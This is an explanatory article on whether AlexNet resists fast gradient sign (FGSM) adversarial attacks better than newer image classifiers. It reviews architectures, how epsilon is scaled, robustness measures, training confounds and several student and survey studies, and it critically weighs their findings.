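# Are older convolutional networks such as AlexNet harder to fool with gradient-sign attacks than newer ones?

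## AlexNet, its successors and the fast gradient sign attack

AlexNet is a convolutional neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built it at the University of Toronto in 2012 and won that year's ImageNet competition with it. Their entry, which averaged the predictions of seven such networks, left the correct category out of its top five guesses on 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Later classifiers are much more accurate.

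An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. In several comparisons, such alterations fooled AlexNet less often than they fooled its successors. These tests often use the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack from 2014. But AlexNet differs from recent networks in almost every respect, including depth, filter size, training method and accuracy. If it is fooled less often, any of these differences could be the reason, and so could a mistake in the test.

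### AlexNet's layers and training

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described AlexNet, a network with eight layers of learned weights. The first five are convolutional, meaning that each slides a set of small filters across its input and records how strongly every patch matches each filter. The last three are fully connected, with a separate weight for every pairing of an input and an output. AlexNet descends from LeNet, a five-layer network built in the 1990s to read digits. *A Survey of the Recent Architectures of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) treats AlexNet as the first deep convolutional network.

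| Layer | Filters or units | Filter size | Weights (millions) | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 96 | 11×11, stride 4 | 0.03 | Response normalisation, pooling |
| Convolution 2 | 256 | 5×5 | 0.31 | Response normalisation, pooling |
| Convolution 3 | 384 | 3×3 | 0.88 | – |
| Convolution 4 | 384 | 3×3 | 0.66 | – |
| Convolution 5 | 256 | 3×3 | 0.44 | Pooling |
| Fully connected 1 | 4,096 | – | 37.7 | Dropout |
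| Fully connected 2 | 4,096 | – | 16.8 | Dropout |
| Fully connected 3 | 1,000 | – | 4.1 | Probabilities for the 1,000 categories |

AlexNet has about 60 million weights, more than nine tenths of them in its three fully connected layers. Its first layer is unusual by later standards. The filters cover 11 by 11 pixels and move four pixels at a time (the stride), which shrinks a 224 by 224 image to a grid of roughly 55 by 55. Pooling layers shrink the grid further by keeping only the largest value in each 3 by 3 neighbourhood. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the function max(0, x), follows every layer except the last. The Toronto group chose it because networks trained several times faster with it than with the smooth S-shaped functions then in use. Response normalisation reduces a filter's output wherever neighbouring filters also respond strongly. AlexNet has no batch normalisation, a different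 kind of layer that dates from 2015 and appears in most later convolutional designs.

The group trained the network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusted every weight slightly after each batch of 128 images to reduce the error on that batch. A momentum of 0.9 carried most of each update into the next, and a weight decay of 0.0005 pulled all weights slightly towards zero. The learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, started at 0.01, and the group cut it tenfold three times over about 90 passes through 1.2 million images. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards.

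The network had enough weights to memorise its training set easily, and Krizhevsky and colleagues mainly used dropout and data augmentation to prevent this. Dropout set each unit in the first two fully connected layers to zero with probability one half during training. For augmentation, they cut random 224 by 224 patches out of 256 by 256 images, mirrored them, and shifted their colours along the directions in which colours vary most across ImageNet. The colour shifts alone reduced the error by more than a percentage point.

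The name "AlexNet" also covers variants of this network. In *One weird trick for parallelizing convolutional neural networks*, Krizhevsky (2014) merged the two halves that had run on separate graphics cards into one, with 64 first-layer filters instead of 96. PyTorch, a neural network library, bases its AlexNet on that variant, but its *Source code for torchvision.models.alexnet* gives the fourth layer 256 filters where Krizhevsky had 384, and leaves out response normalisation. The developers trained the supplied weights with what they call a "simplified training recipe", and with them the network classifies 56.5% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. Attacks on this version therefore test a close variant of the 2012 winner.

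### The designs that followed

VGG (2014) replaced AlexNet's large filters with stacks of 3 by 3 filters at stride 1 and increased the depth to 19 layers. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, pointed out that three such layers cover the same patch as one 7 by 7 layer but need 27C² weights instead of 49C², where C is the number of channels. They also dropped response normalisation, which had cut AlexNet's error by 1.4 points but did not improve their 11-layer network.

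Inception (2014) ran filters of several sizes side by side and joined their outputs. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) reports that its 22-layer version, GoogLeNet, used a twelfth as many parameters as AlexNet. ResNet (2015) added each block's input back to its output, which made it practical to train networks of more than a hundred layers. DenseNet (2016) fed each layer's output to all later layers in the same block. MobileNet (2017) split each convolution into one filter per channel and a 1 by 1 mixing step, which reduced computation so that the network could run on a phone. EfficientNet (2019) increased depth, width and image size together in fixed proportions.

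Vision transformers (2020) use almost no convolution. They cut the image into patches and pass information between the patches by attention, a learned weighted average. ConvNeXt (2022) returned to convolution but adopted several design choices from transformers, including larger filters and fewer normalisation layers.

PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights* gives accuracies for all of these families, measured on the same images, each with a single crop.

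| Network | Year of design | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 (2014 variant) | 61.1 | 56.5% |
| VGG-16 | 2014 | 138.4 | 71.6% |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 6.6 | 69.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 25.6 | 76.1% or 80.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2016 | 8.0 | 74.4% |
| MobileNetV2 | 2018 | 3.5 | 71.9% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 2019 | 5.3 | 77.7% |
| ViT-B/16 (vision transformer) | 2020 | 86.6 | 81.1% |
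| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 2022 | 28.6 | 82.5% |

Parameter count is of very little use here. Accuracy rises fairly steadily with the year, with the small MobileNet as the main exception, so ranking the networks by year is nearly the same as ranking them by accuracy. This makes it hard to separate the effect of age on robustness from the effect of accuracy. ResNet-50 has two accuracies because PyTorch distributes weights from two rounds of training.

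### The fast gradient sign method

Training adjusts a network's weights θ to lower the loss J(θ, x, y), which is large when the network gives the correct label y of the image x a low probability. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed keeping the weights fixed and changing the image to raise the loss. This is a white-box attack because the attacker has to know the weights to compute gradients.

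Suppose the attacker adds a perturbation η to the image. For small changes the loss is close to linear:

J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

Here n is the number of input values and gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the i-th of them. The attacker may change no value by more than ε, the perturbation size. Since that limit applies to each value separately, the attacker can maximise each term on its own. The largest value gᵢηᵢ can take is ε|gᵢ|, and it takes that value when ηᵢ is the full step ε in the direction of the sign of gᵢ. Doing this for every input at once gives the method its formula and its name:

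x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

The attack requires one forward and one backward pass through the network. To the extent that the linear approximation holds, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the |gᵢ|, or εnm, where n is the number of inputs and m is the mean absolute gradient per input.

The factor n is what makes tiny changes dangerous. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 input values. Let the mean absolute gradient be 0.001, so that changing any one value has next to no effect, and let ε be 0.01 on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1. The loss then rises by 0.01 × 0.001 × 150,528, which is about 1.5. With the usual logarithmic loss, a network that gave the correct category a probability of 0.90 now gives it 0.20. Random noise of the same size does almost nothing, because its pushes mostly cancel. If all the gradients had the same magnitude,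 randomly chosen signs would typically move the loss by about 0.004, nearly 400 times less. (One should not conclude that doubling n doubles the damage, since m itself changes with image size.)

The formula gives the exact worst possible perturbation for logistic regression, which is linear apart from its final squashing function. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% under attack with ε at 0.25. Deeper networks did little better. A maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

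"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" takes the attack's success as evidence that modern networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Designers choose units like the ReLU because nearly linear networks are easy to train, but the same near-linearity makes them vulnerable to a linear attack. This is a good explanation of why the attack works at all. It is less promising as an explanation of why AlexNet should do better than its successors, because AlexNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet are all built from ReLUs. If the linear explanation is right, the difference between two networks has to come from the size of their gradients relative to the margin by which each favored the correct answer before the attack.

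The linear approximation may also fail for one of the networks. The attack takes a single step using the gradient at the original image, so a network can withstand it without being robust if that gradient poorly predicts how the loss changes over the step.

### What ε measures

A perturbation size can only be interpreted if its scale is known, and three scales are in common use. On the 0 to 1 scale of the example above, 0.01 is a change of 2.55 brightness levels out of 255. On the 0 to 255 scale, the same change is 2.55. The 2012 AlexNet took its inputs on the 0 to 255 scale, since Krizhevsky and colleagues subtracted the average training image but did not rescale the pixel values. Simonyan and Zisserman likewise only subtracted an average colour. Mixing up these two scales makes the perturbation 255 times too large or too small, which people tend to notice because the attack either wrecks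 the picture or does nothing.

Attack strength is easier to misstate when inputs are normalised. Many current pipelines subtract a mean from each colour channel and then divide by a standard deviation, which is about 0.226 on the 0 to 1 scale for PyTorch's ImageNet networks. If a researcher adds 0.01 after this division, the actual change to the image is 0.01 × 0.226, or 0.0023, little more than half a brightness level. The attack is then less than a quarter as strong as stated. In the worked example, the loss would rise by 0.34 instead of 1.5 and the correct category would keep a probability of 0.64 instead of dropping to 0.20, so a network that failed the test at the intended strength would pass.

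A mistake like this can affect some networks more than others. PyTorch warns that there is no standard preprocessing and that it can vary between model families and even between versions of the same weights. Some published Inception weights, for instance, require division by 0.5. A single ε of 0.01 in normalised units would then change Inception's images by 0.005 and AlexNet's by 0.0023, and AlexNet would seem more robust partly because its images had been changed less than half as much.

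The 2014 paper uses three scales for pixel values. Those of the digits run from 0 to 1. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.1 on preprocessed images with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. For GoogLeNet they used 0.007, which they said was the smallest step of an 8-bit image after conversion. That step is 0.0039 on the 0 to 1 scale, so GoogLeNet's inputs must have spanned nearly two units.

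### Three measures of robustness

Even with ε settled, robustness can be measured in several ways. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the network still classifies correctly after an attack of a stated size. Retained accuracy is robust accuracy divided by accuracy on unaltered images, which gives the share of originally correct answers that survive the attack. Minimal distortion is the smallest change an attacker can find that alters the network's answer for a given image, and it is usually summarized as the median over images.

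These can disagree, as the following invented numbers show.

| | Older network | Newer network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 56% | 80% |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 1/255 | 14% | 16% |
| Retained accuracy at ε = 1/255 | 25% | 20% |
| Median minimal distortion, correct images only | 0.5/255 | 0.7/255 |

The newer network has higher robust accuracy, 16% to 14%, and a larger median distortion. The older one retains a larger share of its original accuracy, because its 14 points are a quarter of a smaller total. These results are consistent because the two networks' correct answers fail at different distortions. Most of the newer network's fail near 0.7/255 and few last beyond 1/255, whereas many of the older network's fail at small distortions but some withstand much larger ones. If the test had used an ε of 0.6/255, the newer network would have retained more than half of its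 correct answers and the older one less than half, reversing their ranking by retained accuracy.

The measures also handle differences in accuracy differently. AlexNet is right 56% of the time, so its robust accuracy cannot exceed 56%. Retained accuracy removes this limit but compares the networks on different images. The images AlexNet gets right are presumably easier, with a single large object in plain view, while those a newer network gets right include harder images that it may have only barely classified correctly. Testing only on images that both networks classify correctly would be fairer. Minimal distortion has the same problem as retained accuracy if a study measures it only on correctly classified images. If the study also includes misclassified images and counts them as zero distortion, the difference in accuracy affects the result again.

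### Architecture and training recipe

An architecture is the layers of a network and the way they connect. The training recipe is everything else that went into the weights: the optimiser (the rule for updating them), the length of training, augmentation, regularisation such as weight decay, and any pretraining on other data. The same architecture can be trained with many recipes. PyTorch's two sets of ResNet-50 weights differ by almost five points of accuracy, although the layers are the same. Hugging Face's *Model card for resnet50.ra_in1k* describes another ResNet-50, trained with stronger random augmentation, averaging of the weights over the course of training, and RMSProp instead of plain SGD. RMSProp is an adaptive optimiser, which rescales the step separately for each weight.

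Some of AlexNet's successors were trained much more like it than others. Among the early ones, VGG allows the cleanest comparison. Simonyan and Zisserman wrote that their training "generally follows" that of the 2012 paper. They used the same momentum, weight decay, dropout and starting learning rate, with a batch of 256 instead of 128 and somewhat fewer passes through the data. If their VGG were easier to fool than the original AlexNet, it would be hard to attribute the difference to training. GoogLeNet is harder to compare because Szegedy and colleagues repeatedly changed how they sampled images in the months before the competition, sometimes continuing with networks that had already finished training. They acknowledged that they could not name one best way to train the design. Between AlexNet and an EfficientNet, practically everything has changed, so comparing them is confounded, meaning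 that architecture and training vary together and the comparison cannot show which one produced the difference.

Batch normalisation is hard to classify as either architecture or training. It rescales the values inside a network using the statistics of the current batch of images. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) calls it part of the architecture, which seems right, since it is a layer. Once training ends, though, it is only a fixed linear transformation, and most of its effect comes through what it does during training. The paper's experiments show how hard that effect is to isolate. Adding the layer to an Inception network and changing nothing else raised accuracy from 72.2% to 72.7%. The better-known gain, to 74.8%, also involved multiplying the learning rate by 30, removing dropout, cutting the penalty on large weights to a fifth and distorted the training images less.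 The original network could not have been trained this way, since its training broke down at only five times its usual learning rate. Training both networks in the same way may therefore be impossible, or may mean using a recipe that suits one of them badly.

Dropout appears in the code that defines AlexNet, but it belongs more naturally with the training recipe because it acts only during training, not when the network classifies test images. Goodfellow and colleagues judged that dropout gives no significant protection against adversarial examples, though most of their measurements came from small networks for handwritten digits.

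Input size is a third factor in the comparison. The ResNet-50 on Hugging Face was trained on 224-pixel images, but its developers recommend testing at 288 pixels, which raises the number of values an attacker can change from 150,528 to 248,832. A fair comparison has to use the same input size for every network or at least report the sizes used.

### Four rival explanations

If AlexNet does withstand FGSM better than newer networks, the reason could be design features that designers later abandoned, such as few layers, large filters, and a first layer that applies its filters only at every fourth pixel. Age would then matter only because older networks tend to have these features. AlexNet would keep its advantage over a ResNet whether both were trained with the 2012 recipe or a current one.

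The cause could instead be AlexNet's low accuracy, whatever produced it. A network that separates similar categories less finely may also react less sharply to small changes in the image. Testing this requires no training, because some later designs are about as inaccurate as AlexNet. SqueezeNet, a deliberately small network from 2016, has 1.2 million parameters and an accuracy of 58% in PyTorch's list. If accuracy is the cause, SqueezeNet should resist about as well as AlexNet, despite being four years newer and a fiftieth of the size.

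The training recipe is a third possible explanation, and training certainly can make a large difference. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a larger version of their maxout network on attacked digits as well as clean ones, its error under attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. This method, called adversarial training, aims directly at robustness, and nobody trained the standard AlexNet that way. It is much less clear whether ordinary differences between recipes, such as SGD or an adaptive optimiser, or light or heavy augmentation, have a sizeable effect. If they do, two sets of weights for the same ResNet-50, trained with different recipes, should differ in robustness.

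The last possibility is that AlexNet's apparent advantage comes from how it was tested. AlexNet could look more robust than it is if ε is on the wrong scale, if the tester reports retained rather than robust accuracy, or if the gradient at the starting point is misleading. Such an advantage should shrink or disappear once the tester measures ε on the raw pixels, scores both networks on the same images and replaces the single-step attack with a stronger one.

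## Small studies that train an old and a new network and attack both

The most direct way to test whether older networks withstand FGSM better is to train an old network and a newer one on the same images and attack both. This takes only one graphics card, so students and small research groups have done it many times. Their results disagree, and in several cases the attack appears not to have worked as intended, judging by the reported numbers.

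### A student project on German traffic signs

One of the clearest results in AlexNet's favour comes from *Adversarial Robustness of Traffic Sign Recognition*, a student poster by Zhu, Hasanpoor and Tuangcharoentip for a machine learning course at the Stevens Institute of Technology. They asked whether undefended modern networks resist FGSM better than undefended older ones. They used the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which contains photographs of 43 kinds of road sign. They converted the photographs to greyscale, normalised them, and used 80% for training and 20% for testing.

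The students trained AlexNet with SGD and a compact VGG-style network with Adam, an adaptive optimiser, each for 50 epochs (passes through the training images). They also trained a pretrained EfficientNet-B0 for 10 more epochs, again with Adam. They tested seven perturbation sizes from 0.001 to 0.1 and reported exact accuracies for two. The retained accuracies in the table are calculated from their figures.

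| Network | Optimiser, epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.01 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.05 | Retained, ε = 0.01 | Retained, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | SGD, 50 | 87.72% | 83.32% | 63.63% | 95.0% | 72.5% |
| VGG-style | Adam, 50 | 98.15% | 67.50% | 36.95% | 68.8% | 37.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0, pretrained | Adam, 10 | 99.30% | 43.20% | 37.44% | 43.5% | 37.7% |

AlexNet is the least accurate of the three on clean images by more than ten points, but the most accurate under both attacks, so it ranks first whether one measures robust accuracy or retained accuracy. This lead depends on the attack being strong enough. If accuracy falls in roughly a straight line between 0 and 0.01, AlexNet would remain the least accurate of the three until an ε of about 0.002, where it would overtake the EfficientNet, and it would overtake the VGG-style network at about 0.004.

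At 0.01 the ranking follows the age of the designs exactly. At 0.05 it does not, because the VGG-style network and the EfficientNet are half a point apart, which is less than the expected sampling error even with 10,000 test images. The VGG-style network is small and simple and follows a pattern from 2014, while the EfficientNet is a very deep network from 2019. But the students trained both with Adam and trained AlexNet with SGD, so the difference in optimizer fits the results at 0.05 at least as well as the difference in age.

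The optimiser explanation fits the results at 0.01 less well, since 24 points separate the two Adam-trained networks there. However, those two also differ in pretraining and length of training, so the gap is only weak evidence against that explanation. The EfficientNet loses only six more points between 0.01 and 0.05, which can happen when one large step overshoots. At least four things varied along with the age of the design: the optimiser, the number of epochs, pretraining and clean accuracy.

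Zhu and colleagues attribute the EfficientNet's weakness to its depth and modern design, but also to transfer learning (the reuse of pretrained weights), which is a matter of training. Depth is not a convincing explanation of their results, because the VGG-style network, which they describe as shallow, did worse than AlexNet, which they describe as deep. They also report an accuracy of 88% for the EfficientNet after adversarial training. If that figure refers to attacked images, as seems likely, changing only the training moved the same architecture from well behind the ordinary AlexNet to level with it or ahead.

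In their poster, Zhu and colleagues do not mention random seeds or repeated runs, so readers cannot tell how much the figures would change if they trained the same networks again. They also do not give the input size, which may have differed between the networks. A 32 by 32 pixel greyscale image has 1,024 values for an attacker to change, whereas a colour image at EfficientNet-B0's usual 224 by 224 has 147 times as many.

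They also do not say whether they added ε before or after normalising the images. A study of defences for small devices shows how easily the scale can go wrong. In *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026) attacked pretrained versions of ResNet-50, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0 on 500 images that all three classified correctly. At equal ε, FGSM should distort the images about equally for all three, but at a stated ε of 0.05 the measured distortion was almost twice as large for ResNet-50 as for MobileNetV2 (26.3 and 31.9 decibels; lower means more distorted). For EfficientNet-B0 the measure stayed at 4.56 decibels whatever the ε, which Mukta and colleagues attribute to scaling built into the network. They report that an ε of 0.001 fooled this network on all 500 images, but the scaling problem makes that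 result hard to interpret.

### The same signs, with AlexNet in last place

Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), at the University of Tsukuba, tested nearly the same three networks on the same benchmark and found the opposite. In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, they mainly studied whether several networks voting together are safer than one, but they also attacked each network separately. They used both FGSM and projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the gradient-sign step in small moves while keeping the total change within ε. Their PGD attack took ten steps from a random starting point.

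| Network | Clean, Tsukuba | FGSM at 0.05, Tsukuba | PGD at 0.05, Tsukuba | FGSM at 0.05, Stevens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.28% | 92.15% | 41.62% | 63.63% |
| VGG-16 (VGG-style at Stevens) | 97.34% | 96.04% | 51.29% | 36.95% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 98.16% | 96.77% | 51.12% | 37.44% |

AlexNet has the lowest accuracy in every Tsukuba column. It still does worst after adjusting for clean accuracy, retaining 44% of its correct answers under PGD, while the other two networks retain 52% to 53%. Gao and colleagues repeated the test on Arabic traffic signs, where accuracy under PGD at 0.05 was 77.9% for AlexNet, 89.4% for VGG-16 and 92.2% for EfficientNet-B0.

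In my table the disagreement in size is as important as the disagreement in rank.

FGSM at a stated ε of 0.05 lowered the EfficientNet's accuracy by 1.4 points in the Tsukuba study and by 62 points in the Stevens study. Ordinary differences in training are unlikely to explain such a large gap between two undefended networks with the same architecture. It is more likely that the two teams measured ε on different scales or that one of the attacks was faulty.

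Gao and colleagues do not name the optimiser, the scale of ε, or the network whose gradients they used to make the attacked images. The choice of network could greatly affect the results. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026), FGSM images made with a VGG network's gradients cut that network's accuracy from 98% to about 18%, while AlexNet's accuracy on the same images fell only from 90% to about 77%. This comparison favours AlexNet because the attack was white-box only for VGG, and attacks transferred from a different network are usually weaker.

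### AlexNet on digits and small photographs

Around 2018, Ben Daya, Shafiee and colleagues at the University of Waterloo and the car-parts maker Continental ran a broader comparison, reported in *On Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. They trained 18 networks on the handwritten digits of MNIST and 11 on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. The architectures included AlexNet, LeNet, GoogLeNet, SqueezeNet and Network in Network (NIN), a 2013 design that places tiny fully connected networks inside its convolutional layers. They tested ResNet-20 only on the digits and VGG-16 only on the photographs. Where they could, they trained each architecture from three kinds of random starting weights (Gaussian, MSRA and Xavier). To give every network the same test, they attacked 1,000 images from each set that all the networks had classified correctly.

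On the digits, AlexNet, NIN and SqueezeNet were the hardest to fool and ResNet-20 was the easiest. On the photographs, NIN and SqueezeNet were the hardest and LeNet-5 was the easiest. Age does not predict this order. SqueezeNet is newer than ResNet, and LeNet, the oldest design, is more than a decade older than AlexNet.

The most useful comparison is between the AlexNet and the LeNet-5 that started from Gaussian weights, because their clean accuracies on CIFAR-10 were nearly equal, at 79.0% and 79.6%. An iterative FGSM attack with ε at 2, presumably out of 255, fooled AlexNet on 20.6% of the images and LeNet-5 on 77.2%. Accuracy cannot explain this difference, and LeNet-5 was easier to fool despite being older, so something else about AlexNet protected it. It may have been size, since this AlexNet had 4.25 million weights and LeNet-5 had 0.09 million, although Ben Daya and colleagues found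 no clear link between size and robustness across all their networks. They do not report the optimiser or the length of training.

Starting weights made little difference to FGSM, except on the digits when the networks started from Gaussian weights. FGSM never fooled that AlexNet and hardly ever fooled that LeNet, even at an ε of 0.3. The group wrote that they had "no explanation" for this. A likely one is gradient masking, in which a network's gradients are a poor guide for the attack. If the gradients are so small that the computer rounds them to zero, their sign is also zero and FGSM leaves the image unchanged. Another of the group's tests, an attack that changes a single pixel and uses no gradients, gives weak evidence for this. It rarely worked on digits, but its highest success rate there, 3.5%, was against the same LeNet that FGSM hardly ever fooled.

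A more recent study, *Regularized Adversarial Training for Robust CNN Image Classification* (Pham, Ho and Doan, 2025), is much less favourable to AlexNet. It compared AlexNet with five newer networks before testing its own defences. With FGSM at a large ε of 0.1, AlexNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 89.1% to 30.9%, while ResNet-50's fell from 93.1% to 61.3%. AlexNet was also last on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet, where it kept 23.4% and the next weakest network kept 56.3%. It did better only on MNIST, where it ranked third of six.

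These figures would be strong evidence against AlexNet if one could trust the measurements. Every percentage for the undefended networks on MNIST and ImageNet is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests a test on very few images, perhaps only 64. Pham and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 79.7% for AlexNet on ImageNet, while PyTorch reports 56.5% for its version. With the same ε, PGD left AlexNet with 71.9% accuracy on ImageNet, so a hundred small steps did far less damage than one large one. The basic iterative method, which is almost the same attack without the random start, left it with 0%. At least one of the attacks was probably not working properly. The study also used a single fixed random seed, which makes the results reproducible but doesn't show how much they vary between seeds.

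### Older and newer networks without AlexNet

If age itself protected a network, the effect should also appear in comparisons that leave out AlexNet. The closest result is from another student project, Pogrebitskiy and Wyant's *Adversarial Robustness of Different Network Structures*, done for a 2024 course at Northeastern University. They trained each network on MNIST for 50 epochs and attacked it with ε at 0.2.

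| Network | Year of design | Clean accuracy | FGSM | Iterative attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 1998 | 99.27% | 81.84% | 30.73% |
| VGG | 2014 | 99.51% | 78.65% | 22.52% |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 99.40% | 78.23% | 36.59% |
| ResNet | 2015 | 99.34% | 75.99% | 41.63% |

Under FGSM, LeNet, the oldest network, does best and ResNet, the newest, does worst, six points behind LeNet. The clean accuracies are within a quarter of a point of each other, so they cannot explain the gap. Under the iterative attack, however, ResNet does best and beats LeNet by eleven points. FGSM alone would have suggested that older networks are more robust. A plain network with two fully connected layers does worse than all of these under both attacks, with 52.5% under FGSM and 19.0% under the iterative attack, so simplicity alone evidently does not make a network robust.

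In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, a skin-cancer benchmark from December 2025, Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan trained five networks to tell benign from malignant lesions. They trained each network the same way, with Adam for 50 epochs on images of 224 by 224 pixels, which avoids the main weakness of the traffic-sign poster. They attacked 660 test images with ε at 4/255.

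| Network | Year of design | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 88.94% | 65.00% | 0.91% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2016 | 89.55% | 47.88% | 0.45% |
| MobileNetV2 | 2018 | 85.15% | 55.91% | 0.30% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 2019 | 88.03% | 56.36% | 0.00% |
| ConvNeXt | 2022 | 87.73% | 61.67% | 15.15% |

The oldest network does best under FGSM, but it beats the newest by only 22 images, and the second oldest does worst. Under PGD the newest network does best by a clear margin. All five were trained with the same optimiser and number of epochs, so these cannot explain the differences. Chance might explain some of them, because Neethunath and colleagues trained each network only once, which they acknowledge as a limitation. After adversarial training, ResNet-50 classified 60.2% of clean images correctly but 82.7% of the images that FGSM had altered. An attack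 designed to raise the loss should not improve accuracy by 22 points, so the testing may have a fault that also affects the results for the networks trained without adversarial training.

Zarras et al. (2025), in *Testing the limits*, also found that older networks had no consistent advantage. Under FGSM, LeNet scored 80% on digits, while VGG-11, a small VGG, scored 92%. LeNet did better on pictures of clothing, by 39% to 27%, and both scored 19% on CIFAR-10. The group chose the optimiser to suit each network, so this comparison has the same problem as the poster's. A small loss of accuracy can also mislead. MobileNetV2 lost only three points on CIFAR-10, but its accuracy before the attack was just 18%, and guessing among the ten categories would give 10%.

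Clean accuracy also confounds other comparisons of this type. *On the uncertainty principle of neural networks*, a 2025 paper, describes more accurate networks as more sensitive to gradient attacks. However, on CIFAR-10 it compares a simple four-layer network with about 60% accuracy to a ResNet and a GoogLeNet with nearly 90%, so accuracy and architecture change together. Ben Daya and colleagues compared networks of the same architecture and found instead that the more accurate ones were usually harder to fool.

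Which network is more robust can even depend on the strength of the attack. In *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, John and Behmanush (2026) adapted three pretrained networks to MNIST and attacked them with a wide range of ε. Under the weakest attack, MobileNetV2 kept 96% accuracy and the other two kept 77% to 78%. Under the strongest, MobileNetV2 kept 10% and the others kept 33% to 37%. These results are somewhat uncertain, because on CIFAR-10 random noise hurt DenseNet-121 about as much as FGSM did. Noise of equal size should do much less harm, so part of the damage may have come from how the researchers prepared the images.

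### Why repeating such studies cannot identify the cause

The sample size for judging whether older designs are more robust is the number of designs tested, which was three at Stevens and five at Northeastern. The thousands of test images are a large sample only for measuring how a particular set of weights performs. Three networks will rank in order of age, with the oldest most robust, one time in six by chance alone.

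More studies would reduce the role of chance, but they would not remove the confounding as long as AlexNet and newer networks are trained differently. People tend to train AlexNet with SGD because Krizhevsky and colleagues did, and to use pretrained weights for newer networks because libraries supply them. A small comparison can still find a pattern worth testing, and the Stevens poster and the Waterloo study give some reason to test AlexNet further. The contrary results from Tsukuba and from Pham and colleagues are not reliable enough to rule out an advantage for AlexNet, but they do show that the advantage is far from universal.

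The Stevens students could have learned much more from one additional run, with AlexNet trained by Adam and everything else unchanged. If its accuracy at an ε of 0.05 had dropped from 64% to near 37%, the optimiser would have become the most likely cause of the difference between the networks. If it had stayed near 64%, the optimiser would have been an unlikely cause, leaving the design, the pretraining and AlexNet's lower accuracy on clean images as possible causes.

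## Surveys of published ImageNet models from 2012 onwards

Several research groups have attacked publicly available networks trained by others. Such a survey can use ImageNet instead of digits or road signs, and can cover dozens of designs, while a student project usually covers three. But the researchers don't control the training, so they can't separate the effects of architecture from those of the training recipe.

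### Eighteen networks, with AlexNet at the top

The strongest evidence for AlexNet comes from *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, in which Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) attacked 18 networks from seven families: AlexNet, VGG, Inception, ResNet, DenseNet, MobileNet and NASNet, a 2017 network whose building blocks came from an automatic search. They drew 1,000 images at random from ImageNet's validation set and, for each network, excluded the images it already misclassified. They used both untargeted attacks, which succeeded if the network gave any wrong answer, and targeted attacks, which succeeded only if it gave a particular wrong category, either a random one or the one it considered least likely.

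Besides FGSM and its iterative version, I-FGSM, the group used two optimisation-based attacks. The Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack searches for the closest image to the original that scores higher for the target category than for any other. EAD, the elastic-net attack, adds a penalty that favours changing fewer pixels. The group also calculated CLEVER scores for 100 of the images. CLEVER samples gradients around an image to judge how quickly the network's scores can change there, then uses this to estimate a distance within which no attack should succeed.

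FGSM contributed almost nothing to the ranking because its targeted form succeeded in fewer than 3% of cases at every setting, and even less often at larger ε. I-FGSM and C&W reached their targets on nearly every image, so the group compared networks by how much distortion these two attacks needed. For I-FGSM, they searched for the smallest ε that worked on each image. The main ranking is therefore based on how much distortion a strong attack needs to move an image into a random wrong category, whereas the small studies mostly used a single step and counted any wrong answer as a success.

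On this test AlexNet was the most robust of the 18 networks. Su and colleagues describe NASNet, the most accurate, as the most prone to attack. They summarised the relationship between accuracy and distortion in a formula:

ℓ∞ distortion = [2.9 ln(1 − accuracy) + 6.2] × 10⁻²

The ℓ∞ distortion is the largest change to any pixel value. The formula, which uses the logarithm of the error rate, gives a distortion of about 0.038 for AlexNet, which has an accuracy of 56.9%, and about 0.011 for NASNet, which has an accuracy of 82.7%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these are changes of 9.6 and 2.8 brightness levels out of 255, so an attacker would have to change AlexNet's pixels 3.4 times as much as NASNet's. Each halving of the error rate lowers the distortion by 0.02.

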